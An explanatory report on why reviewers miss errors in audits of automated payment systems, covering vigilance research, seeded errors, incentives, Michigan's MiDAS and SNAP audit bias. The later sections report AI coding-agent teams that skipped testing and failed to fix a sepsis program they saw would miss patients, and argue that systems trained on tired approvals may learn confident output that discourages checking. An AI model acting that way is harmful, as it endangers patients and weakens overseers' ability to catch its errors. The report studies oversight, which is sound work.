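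The payments company should therefore audit its clerks' corrections as well as the system's payments. Suppose clerks change 300 proposed payments a month. A reviewer can pick 60 of these at random, work out the right figure for each without seeing the system's or the clerk's, and then compare all three. If the clerks are right about new suppliers but wrong about routine invoices, the company can let them change payments to new suppliers freely and ask for a second opinion when they change routine invoices.

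## Why reviewers miss errors and how to measure what they miss

An audit counts only the errors that reviewers notice. If they notice half, a system that gets 4% of payments wrong will appear to get 2% wrong, and the company may leave it running. *Reviewer sensitivity* is the share of errors in the checked cases that a reviewer catches. Most research on why people miss things comes from radar, aviation and baggage screening, not business audits, so the causes it identifies probably apply to audits better than the miss rates it reports.

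### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, which simulated a radar display, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reported its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

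Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do between signals and could not go back to one they missed, whereas an auditor has to reach a verdict on every file and can reread it. Baggage screening is a closer comparison because screeners also decide about every image. EU rules limit them to 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) found little support for that limit. In a laboratory test, 71 professional screeners examined images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the rest without breaks. Detection did not decline in either group, though the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

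Buser then let a group of screeners at a European airport work for up to an hour. Their detection rate fell over time only when they examined many images per minute. They stopped after about 35 minutes on average, so some may have stopped before their detection rate fell.

### Rare errors

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

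*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a larger gap in a phone game about baggage screening. Players had to look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

At an error rate of 2%, an auditor sees 49 correct payments for every wrong one, and a particular kind of fraud may be far rarer. But the effect could be much smaller for auditors than for screeners, because a payment check takes 15 minutes and is partly arithmetic, while a screener has seconds to search a cluttered picture.

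### Seeing an error and reporting it

A reviewer may miss an error because it looks like a correct payment, or may half-notice it and decide that it isn't worth reporting. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. It uses the share of wrong payments that the reviewer reports, *H*, and the share of correct payments that the reviewer reports by mistake, *F*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

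*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means the reviewer is better at telling wrong payments from correct ones. A higher *c* means the reviewer needs stronger evidence before reporting a payment as wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong payments reported | Correct payments reported by mistake | *d*′ | *c* |
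|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 |
| B | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 0.45 |
| C | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 |

Reviewer B catches more errors than A because B reports payments on weaker evidence, not because B is better at recognising errors. If 8 of 400 payments were wrong, B would catch about 6 of them and raise 16 false alarms, while A would catch about 5 and raise 4. Only C is better at recognising errors.

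Rarity mostly affects how readily people report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets differed by only 0.13, which could be chance. The 1.8 may be too high because smaller studies found larger shifts. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline in detections during long watches also often comes from growing reluctance to report, and ability falls mainly in very demanding tasks.

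The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. Letting a reviewer leave doubtful cases unresolved might help one who is reluctant, but not one who doesn't know what a forged invoice looks like.

The formula for *d*′ assumes that correct and wrong cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. Buser found that this doesn't hold for baggage images and used a variant:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

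With Buser's estimate of 0.65 for *s*, reviewer A scores 2.09 and B scores 2.35, so B now appears somewhat better. A company that finds a few errors a month can't tell which version fits its own work. It should report *H* and *F* themselves and treat the scores as a rough guide.

### Trust and lost practice

Reliable automation gives people less reason to check it. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers carry out several flight tasks in a simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers caught fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught the failures easily. An auditor who also processes invoices and answers phones is more like the volunteers with several tasks.

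Reviewers' skills can also fade. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation in industrial plants and aircraft takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then leaves them the hardest cases. She did not test this experimentally. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, but they often had trouble tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If accounting skills fade in the same way, a clerk might still add up an invoice correctly but no longer notice that something about it is odd.

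### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tracked step by step how 36 people checked short Python programs they had an AI agent write, such as one that calculates what each gym member owes. Each person did six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. The researchers told participants beforehand that the tests covered only basic functions.

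Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The other 43 checks failed at different points:

| How far the check got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Participant checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Participant tested a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
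| Participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant resolved the defect | 28 |

In the gym task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the program would have shown that the member still owed money when the balance should have been zero. Asking the agent to check its code might not have revealed the error, and a test with a cancelled charge would not have. Participants had evidence like that incorrect balance in only 9 of the 43 failures, so being more willing to report errors would not have been enough in most cases.

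The participants rarely realised that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they resolved one. Time was more informative than confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Long pauses in typing were also more common when they succeeded, possibly because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who measured keystrokes could mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

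Detection rates ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. They also rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it. Across all silent defects, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

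The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted trying less hard because of this. But interviews suggest that relying on tests is common in real work too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, mostly from the researchers' own company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An auditor makes a similar mistake by accepting a payment because it matches the invoice, without checking whether a credit note reduced the amount owed.

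### Measuring misses with seeded errors

A company can't count missed errors directly, because nobody has noticed them. It can instead add cases with known errors, called *seeded errors*, to the audit and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport software inserts images of fictional weapons into roughly 1–4% of the X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners report them.

Suppose the payments company mixes 20 seeded errors with its monthly sample of 400 real payments. Its reviewers catch 12 of the 20, so their sensitivity is 60%. They also find four errors among the real payments, which a colleague confirms. The corrected number is:

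errors found / reviewer sensitivity = 4 / 0.6 ≈ 6.7

That is 1.7% of the sample instead of 1%, or about 330 wrong payments in the month instead of 200. It is important to confirm that the four are real errors, because otherwise the formula would multiply false alarms too.

The corrected error rate is uncertain. Reviewers who catch 12 of 20 seeded errors could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from 36% to 81%, which alone puts the corrected rate between 1.2% and 2.8%. Including the sampling error from checking only 400 payments widens the range to roughly 0.6% to 4.7%. Using 100 seeded errors instead of 20 would narrow it only slightly, to about 0.6% to 4.5%, because more of the uncertainty comes from the audit finding just four real errors. If the company checked 1,600 payments and found 16 errors, the range with 20 seeded errors would be about 0.9% to 3.1%.

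Missed errors also weaken the rule that a system passes if reviewers find three or fewer errors in 400 checks. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, they find errors in 1.2% of payments from a system exactly at the 2% limit, and its chance of passing rises from 4% to 29%. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would have to lower the maximum from three errors to one.

#### Making the seeds realistic

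If the seeds are easier to catch than real errors, the correction will be too small. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the seeds but only 40% of real errors. The four errors they found would then imply a total of ten, an error rate of 2.5%, which is over the limit.

Buser compared screeners' detection of seeded images with their results in covert tests, which are closer to a real threat because people try to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint. The data covered 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners, and 1,194 covert tests. Screeners who caught more seeded images also did better in the covert tests, so the seeded images measured something useful. But screeners caught the seeded images more often than the covert items. Buser also cites earlier research in which a third of the seeded images looked unrealistic, so screeners might have recognised them as fakes.

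The payments company could base its seeds on errors it has found before, with new names and amounts. It should include each important kind, because one average can hide large differences. Suppose 15 of the 20 seeds are duplicate payments and 5 are wrong prices, and reviewers catch 11 duplicates but only 1 wrong price. If the four real errors are three duplicates and one wrong price, correcting each kind separately gives:

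3 / (11/15) + 1 / (1/5) ≈ 9.1 errors, or 2.3%

This is also over the limit, although the totals haven't changed. Five seeds are far too few to rely on, but they show which kind of error needs more testing. Seeds based on past errors can't measure sensitivity to a kind of fraud that nobody has caught.

The company has to list the seeds privately and remove them before it calculates the error rate or asks any supplier for a refund. It should also include seeds every month. Twenty seeds raise the share of wrong payments the reviewers see from about 2% to over 6%, which may make them more alert, so a sensitivity measured in a single seeded month could be too high for the other eleven.

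#### Comparing individual reviewers

Twenty seeds a month can reveal a serious problem in a team, but they provide little information about one person. Buser found that a screener needed about 100 seeded images for a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means the test ranks screeners with no random error. Buser recommends at least 0.8 before results have consequences such as compulsory retraining. That would take about 170 images per screener, based on the formula that fitted the airport data. If two people share the payments audit and each gets ten seeds a month, each would need 17 months to reach 170.

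The airport's test also became less reliable over time, probably because nearly everyone's score improved, which left less difference between screeners. In the first half-year, 92 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth, 205 were needed. Buser suggests replacing perhaps 10% of the images each year so that people don't memorise them.

#### Using two reviewers instead

A second reviewer can check the estimate without artificial cases by repeating the audit independently. If the first reviewer finds four errors, the second finds five, and three are the same, the estimated total is 4 × 5 / 3, again about 6.7. This method assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder for the other to find. In practice, both will tend to miss the same well-hidden errors, so the estimate will usually be too low. Repeating all 400 checks would also take 100 hours, compared with 5 hours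 for 20 seeds.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Seeded errors can also train reviewers if they come in a burst with immediate feedback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and slowing down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the improvement carried over when screeners went back to bags that rarely contained targets. Bursts suit tasks that take seconds. A burst of 20 payment cases would take five hours, so the company might prefer shorter exercises.

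Planting a few known errors throughout the work is better supported as a way to measure what reviewers miss than as a way to help them miss less. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people who learned after every case whether they had been right became even more reluctant to report rare targets. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In laboratory tasks, feedback that emphasises misses has made people more willing to report them. This suggests telling auditors promptly about the seeded errors they missed, without confirming every payment they passed correctly. Some of those experiments exaggerated the number of misses, but a company that seeds real errors can give auditors accurate feedback.

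Asking reviewers about specific risks looks promising. In the 36-person study, participants who tested a risk specific to the task resolved 26 of 40 silent defects (65%). In the 31 cases without such a test, participants resolved only two. Participants chose their own tests, though, so part of the gap may reflect their skill rather than the tests. Audit forms can easily include questions such as "Which credit notes apply?" and "Who confirmed the new bank details?" instead of "Is this payment correct?"

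*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people record their own answer before seeing the system's. The experiments on outcome bias support this only indirectly, because they did not test whether auditors who decide first catch more errors. The paper also cites early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so managers should expect some resistance.

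The evidence for shorter sessions is weaker than the 20-minute airport rule suggests. Breaks may still make the work more bearable, and they would matter more if the employer set a fast pace. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes rotating between tasks and regularly working without AI, but reports no trials of either. The payments company could cheaply combine the two by having each auditor spend a week every few months with the clerks who still handle some suppliers' invoices by hand.

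### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents do less of the underlying work, and so lose the knowledge and habits of mind they need to notice errors. Tired supervisors then approve more bad work. If developers train the next system on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output that discourages checking. An audit could cause the same problem if the company used its verdicts for training, because every missed error would be labeled a correct payment.

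The 36-person study suggests the opposite, at least over a single session. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the next three. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second.

The researchers had shown participants their results between rounds, and one participant said that a failure had made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. So people can get better at oversight when they learn what they missed, but an hour or two with a coding agent can't show what happens to an accountant after two years of checking invoices that are nearly always right.

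Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This is a fair point about someone who must approve an agent's steps as it works. An outcome auditor has more time, and one who works out each payment from the contract and delivery note is still practising the skill. The claim seems most plausible for reviewers who only read the system's explanation and click "correct".

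*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws much of its evidence from studies of people using AI or other automation, for example to write essays, and from developers' accounts of their own work. A direct test would follow the same auditors for a year or more and measure their sensitivity with new seeds of similar difficulty. The company could run a small version by telling half of its auditors which seeds they missed and comparing the two groups over time.

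## How incentives, workload and lack of authority weaken audits

A reviewer who can recognise a wrong payment may still have no time to find it, or may report it to a manager who does not want to hear about it. The Federal Reserve's guidance on banks' models sets a useful standard called *effective challenge*. The people who examine a model should have the expertise to judge it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to get it changed. The standard fits AI agents equally well, although the guidance leaves them out.

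Reviewers at the payments company need expertise in areas such as credit notes and volume discounts. They are independent if the manager who chose the system doesn't set their pay or edit their findings, and they have authority if payments stop when they find a serious fault. They also need enough time for each case and direct access to contracts and bank records, because even a senior, independent expert can't review a case properly in one minute using only documents picked by the payments team.

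A separate audit department doesn't guarantee that auditors have the right incentives, enough time or sufficient authority. The Federal Reserve holds that the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on the organisation chart. A small company without an audit department could have an accountant from another office do the audit.

### Less time for each case

Companies often automate so that they can handle more work with the same staff. If the number of reviewers also stays the same, the time for each check is:

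minutes per case = 60 × reviewer hours / (decisions × share checked)

The payments company checks 2% of its payments and has 100 reviewer hours a month.

| Payments a month | Cases checked at 2% | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 400 | 15 |
| 40,000 | 800 | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 1.5 |

When reviewers are rushed, they miss more errors, which can make the system look better. Suppose they catch 80% of errors when they have 15 minutes per payment and 40% when they have three. If the company grows from 20,000 to 100,000 payments a month and review time drops from 15 minutes to three, a constant true error rate of 2% will appear in the monthly report as a fall from 1.6% to 0.8%. Meanwhile, the number of wrong payments will rise from 400 to 2,000.

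The company can avoid this by dropping the 2% sampling rule. The precision of an estimated error rate depends almost entirely on the number of cases checked, not the share, so 400 careful checks are about as informative for 200,000 payments as for 20,000. But at 200,000 payments a month, an error limit of 2% would allow 4,000 wrong payments. If managers still want no more than 400, they need a limit of 0.2%, which takes at least 1,497 error-free checks to support, or about 374 hours of work.

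Other work can also reduce the time reviewers have for audits. Suppose the same staff spend 20 minutes answering each supplier complaint, and complaints rise from 100 a month to 200. The extra complaints take 33 hours, which leaves 10 minutes for each of the 400 checks instead of 15. It's safer to reserve hours for the audit and to report the time per case alongside the error rate.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

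From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, an automated system that was not modern AI, to identify fraud by claimants and impose penalties. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes the financial pressure behind it. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years.

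The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that it was wrong in 93% of the cases reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. Later reviews covered more cases and found lower error rates, though people, including Carr, often quote the 93% as the error rate of the whole system.

| Cases reviewed | Part played by staff | Fraud findings reversed |
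|---|---|---|
| Some of the 53,633 flagged cases, reported in 2016 | Probably none | 93% |
| 14,454 cases, reported in May 2017 | "Some level of staff involvement" | 47.5% |
| 40,195 cases, final review, August 2017 | None in the original decision | 85% |
| 22,589 cases, final review, August 2017 | Program referred the case to an investigator | 44% |

The first row probably covers only decisions the computer made alone, because the agency reviewed more than 20,000 of those in 2016. The second comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on about 28,000 cases. The last two come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) and are the best figures available. By these figures, the agency reversed about 44,100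 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The state's totals don't match exactly, perhaps because it counted cases differently at different times.

The agency reported that in most reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud findings in those cases were still serious errors because they carried a penalty.

Involving a person was not enough to prevent errors. Cases with investigators were reversed about half as often, but the investigators may not have caused the difference, since the cases referred to them may have been different from the start. In 72% of the reversals reported in May 2017, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no wages after that. Averaging over 13 weeks gives $462 for every week, so the person appears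 to have hidden income after losing the job. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

An investigator or auditor who accepted the averaged figure would repeat the computer's error. If 85% of findings were wrong, even ten random cases would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least five wrong ones. But to identify them as wrong, the auditor would have needed weekly wage records from employers and enough independence to question the agency's own rule.

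#### Why the findings continued for almost two years

Appeals gave the agency some warning, but slowly. FOX 17 (2016) reports that a state audit found the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The backlog had started to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS launched, so the system wasn't the only cause. Judges had sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases, which should have made managers doubt the agency's decisions more generally.

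Most people never appealed. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed. Anyone who assumed that unchallenged penalties were correct would have thought the system was working well. An administrative judge could overturn individual findings, but this did not stop the computer from making more.

Michigan Public reports that penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. False findings added to the fund immediately, while the evidence against them waited for review. This doesn't prove that anyone kept the system running for the income.

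The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. When it finished its review two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Carr reports that people had already lost homes to foreclosure, gone bankrupt or had their wages seized. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

### States that audited their own food benefits

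Michigan lacked an effective audit of its fraud findings. SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, had random audits every year, but states still biased them. The federal government pays for the benefits, while states decide who receives them and how much. Each state checks a random sample of its own cases, and federal reviewers recheck some of them. A state could receive a bonus or pay a penalty depending on the resulting error rate. Because people made most of these benefit decisions, the case is evidence about audits rather than AI.

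In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General reported that all eight states it reviewed had used private consultants or review committees to reduce the errors that their auditors found. The auditors searched for more pay slips or unreported expenses that might offset an error, but only when a case looked wrong. In one case, they included earlier pay slips in the average, which reduced the error from $91 to $74. In another, a committee cut a $164 overpayment to $84.

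One state sent 53 cases with errors to its committee, which reduced or removed the error in 16 of them. The state's reported error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%, although its residents received the same benefits as before.

The payments company could do this without anyone intending to cheat. Its reviewers find 8 errors in 400 checks, and the head of accounts asks for those 8 to be rechecked because the result is important. If the second review clears 5 of them, 3 remain and the system passes. Some of those 5 may be correct payments, but nobody rechecked the 392 that passed, so the second review could only lower the error rate. Mixing some passed payments into the second review, as the company does when it tests its reviewers' agreement, removes this bias.

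In the seven states that hired consultants, reported error rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before to the year after. The department's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, objected that other improvements might explain part of the drop. That is reasonable, and states may also have hired help after an unusually bad year. The case notes are stronger evidence of bias, because they record auditors looking for ways to remove particular errors. Four of the seven states soon received bonuses totalling more than $15 million. One state's SNAP director called the bias "an inevitable consequence" of competing for that money.

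The second check, by federal reviewers, was too weak to catch this. None of the 60 federal reviews that the Inspector General examined was fully independent, because reviewers relied on the documents that states chose to send. In 27 of the 60, the reviewers accepted conclusions that were unsupported, questionable or wrong. One state recorded a monthly income of $1,751 and left out at least $350 from the person's uncle, even though the papers it sent showed the payments. A panel had recommended in 1987 that federal staff do all the reviews.

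USDA could not validate the data from 42 of 53 state agencies and therefore published no national error rate for 2015, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. The Justice Department's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million* reports that by 2021 the government had recovered over $67 million from eight state agencies and a consultant. Florida's share was $17.5 million (Justice Department's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*). The Tennessee settlement resolved allegations without a finding of liability. Employees in several states had raised concerns, so at least some of the people doing the audits knew what was wrong but lacked the authority to stop it.

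From October 2027, states with SNAP payment error rates of 6% or more may have to pay 5% to 15% of the benefits themselves, according to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, opposes delaying this charge because a delay would let states with high error rates keep passing the cost to federal taxpayers. The charge gives states a reason to pay benefits correctly, but also a much stronger reason to report low errors, so it makes independent federal checks more important.

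### Paying reviewers to be accurate

Changing who pays the auditor can make audits more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

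The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. A company could still copy the main features by having someone outside the payments department assign the cases and an outside accountant repeat a few of the checks.

Paying reviewers for each error they report would be a mistake. Reviewer A in the earlier example reports 60% of wrong payments and 1% of correct ones, while B reports 80% and 4%. With 8 wrong payments among 400, A reports about 9 payments and B about 22. A bonus of $20 per report would pay B more than twice as much as A, mostly for false alarms. A bonus for a low error rate would instead reward reviewers for reporting less.

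Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine laboratory experiments that compared holding people accountable for results with holding them accountable for how they reach a decision. They found no significant difference overall, but people did better on complex tasks when accountable for results and on simple tasks when accountable for the procedure.

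This is weak support for any particular pay scheme. The results differed greatly even among tasks of similar complexity, and only three experiments used simple tasks. For one of those three, the published table lists nobody in the procedure group. The table's group sizes also add up to more than the reported total of 1,080 people.

In an experiment by Pitesa and Thau, described in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, people made simulated investments for someone else. Those who expected to explain the result made more choices that favoured themselves at the other person's expense, and those who expected to explain their reasoning made fewer. But *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that neither kind of accountability reduced self-interest in moral judgements.

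A fixed salary seems best for payment reviewers, with checks on whether they used original documents and wrote down their own answer first. Twenty seeded errors a month are too few to base one person's pay on. The payments manager's bonus shouldn't depend on the audited error rate unless somebody else controls the audit.

### Responsibility without power

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

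An auditor can end up in the same position. Suppose the auditor signs a report that the payment system is within its error limit, and the company then discovers that it sent $2 million to a fraudster that month. The audit's 400 random checks had only a 2% chance of including that payment. Managers decided how many payments to check and whether to cap the size of payments, but the auditor's name is on the report. One protection is for the report to state what the audit could not have found, who set the number of checks, and which documents the auditor requested but did not receive.

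For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. In Green's view, the policies can therefore make things worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and letting them shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives approved the justification.

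Much of Green's evidence concerns people who use an algorithm's advice while making a decision. Outcome auditors have more time and can see the results, so they may do better. But the second part of the criticism applies well to them, since a monthly audit can make a bad system look respectable. Legal oversight requirements, such as the EU's, don't remove that risk by themselves.

One reply to this criticism is to specify what oversight needs to work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity by people with an assigned role and suitable training. These people need time, resources, enough understanding to see when to act, and enough control to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less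 likely or less severe, not by whether someone was present.

These conditions are sensible, but the framework is a proposal and doesn't show that organisations can meet them, so Green's demand for evidence is still unmet. A company can partly meet it before launch by giving reviewers old cases that include planted errors, at the pace they will have to work. If they catch only 30% of the errors, the company has to hire more reviewers or automate less. It can also run a drill to check whether payments halt when a reviewer reports a serious fault.

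### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Gaube and colleagues also point out that oversight often has to involve several people and departments, each with clearly assigned tasks. When oversight is shared, each person may assume that someone else is checking the final result. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and it can also affect teams of AI agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data provided made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it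 among eight coding agents.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs written by teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they saw that it would miss patients.

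Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one coding agent responsible for the finished program's safety, and letting it change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average compared with an ordinary team. The effect varied across models. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

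Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, a single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once they accounted for whether the agents in each run had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This evidence is only suggestive. The AI model that labelled those behaviours already knew each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in a second task, recommending news articles. All the models were Anthropic's, and the agents were building software, not auditing payments.

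The payments company has a similar division of work. Engineers test the software, clerks check new suppliers, and the bank confirms each transfer. All of them can do their part correctly and the company can still pay an invoice that a credit note had cancelled. One named person should therefore be responsible for whether the finished payments were right, with access to every department's records and the power to stop the system. A written list of what counts as a wrong payment would also help, especially if it was agreed before anyone saw the month's results.
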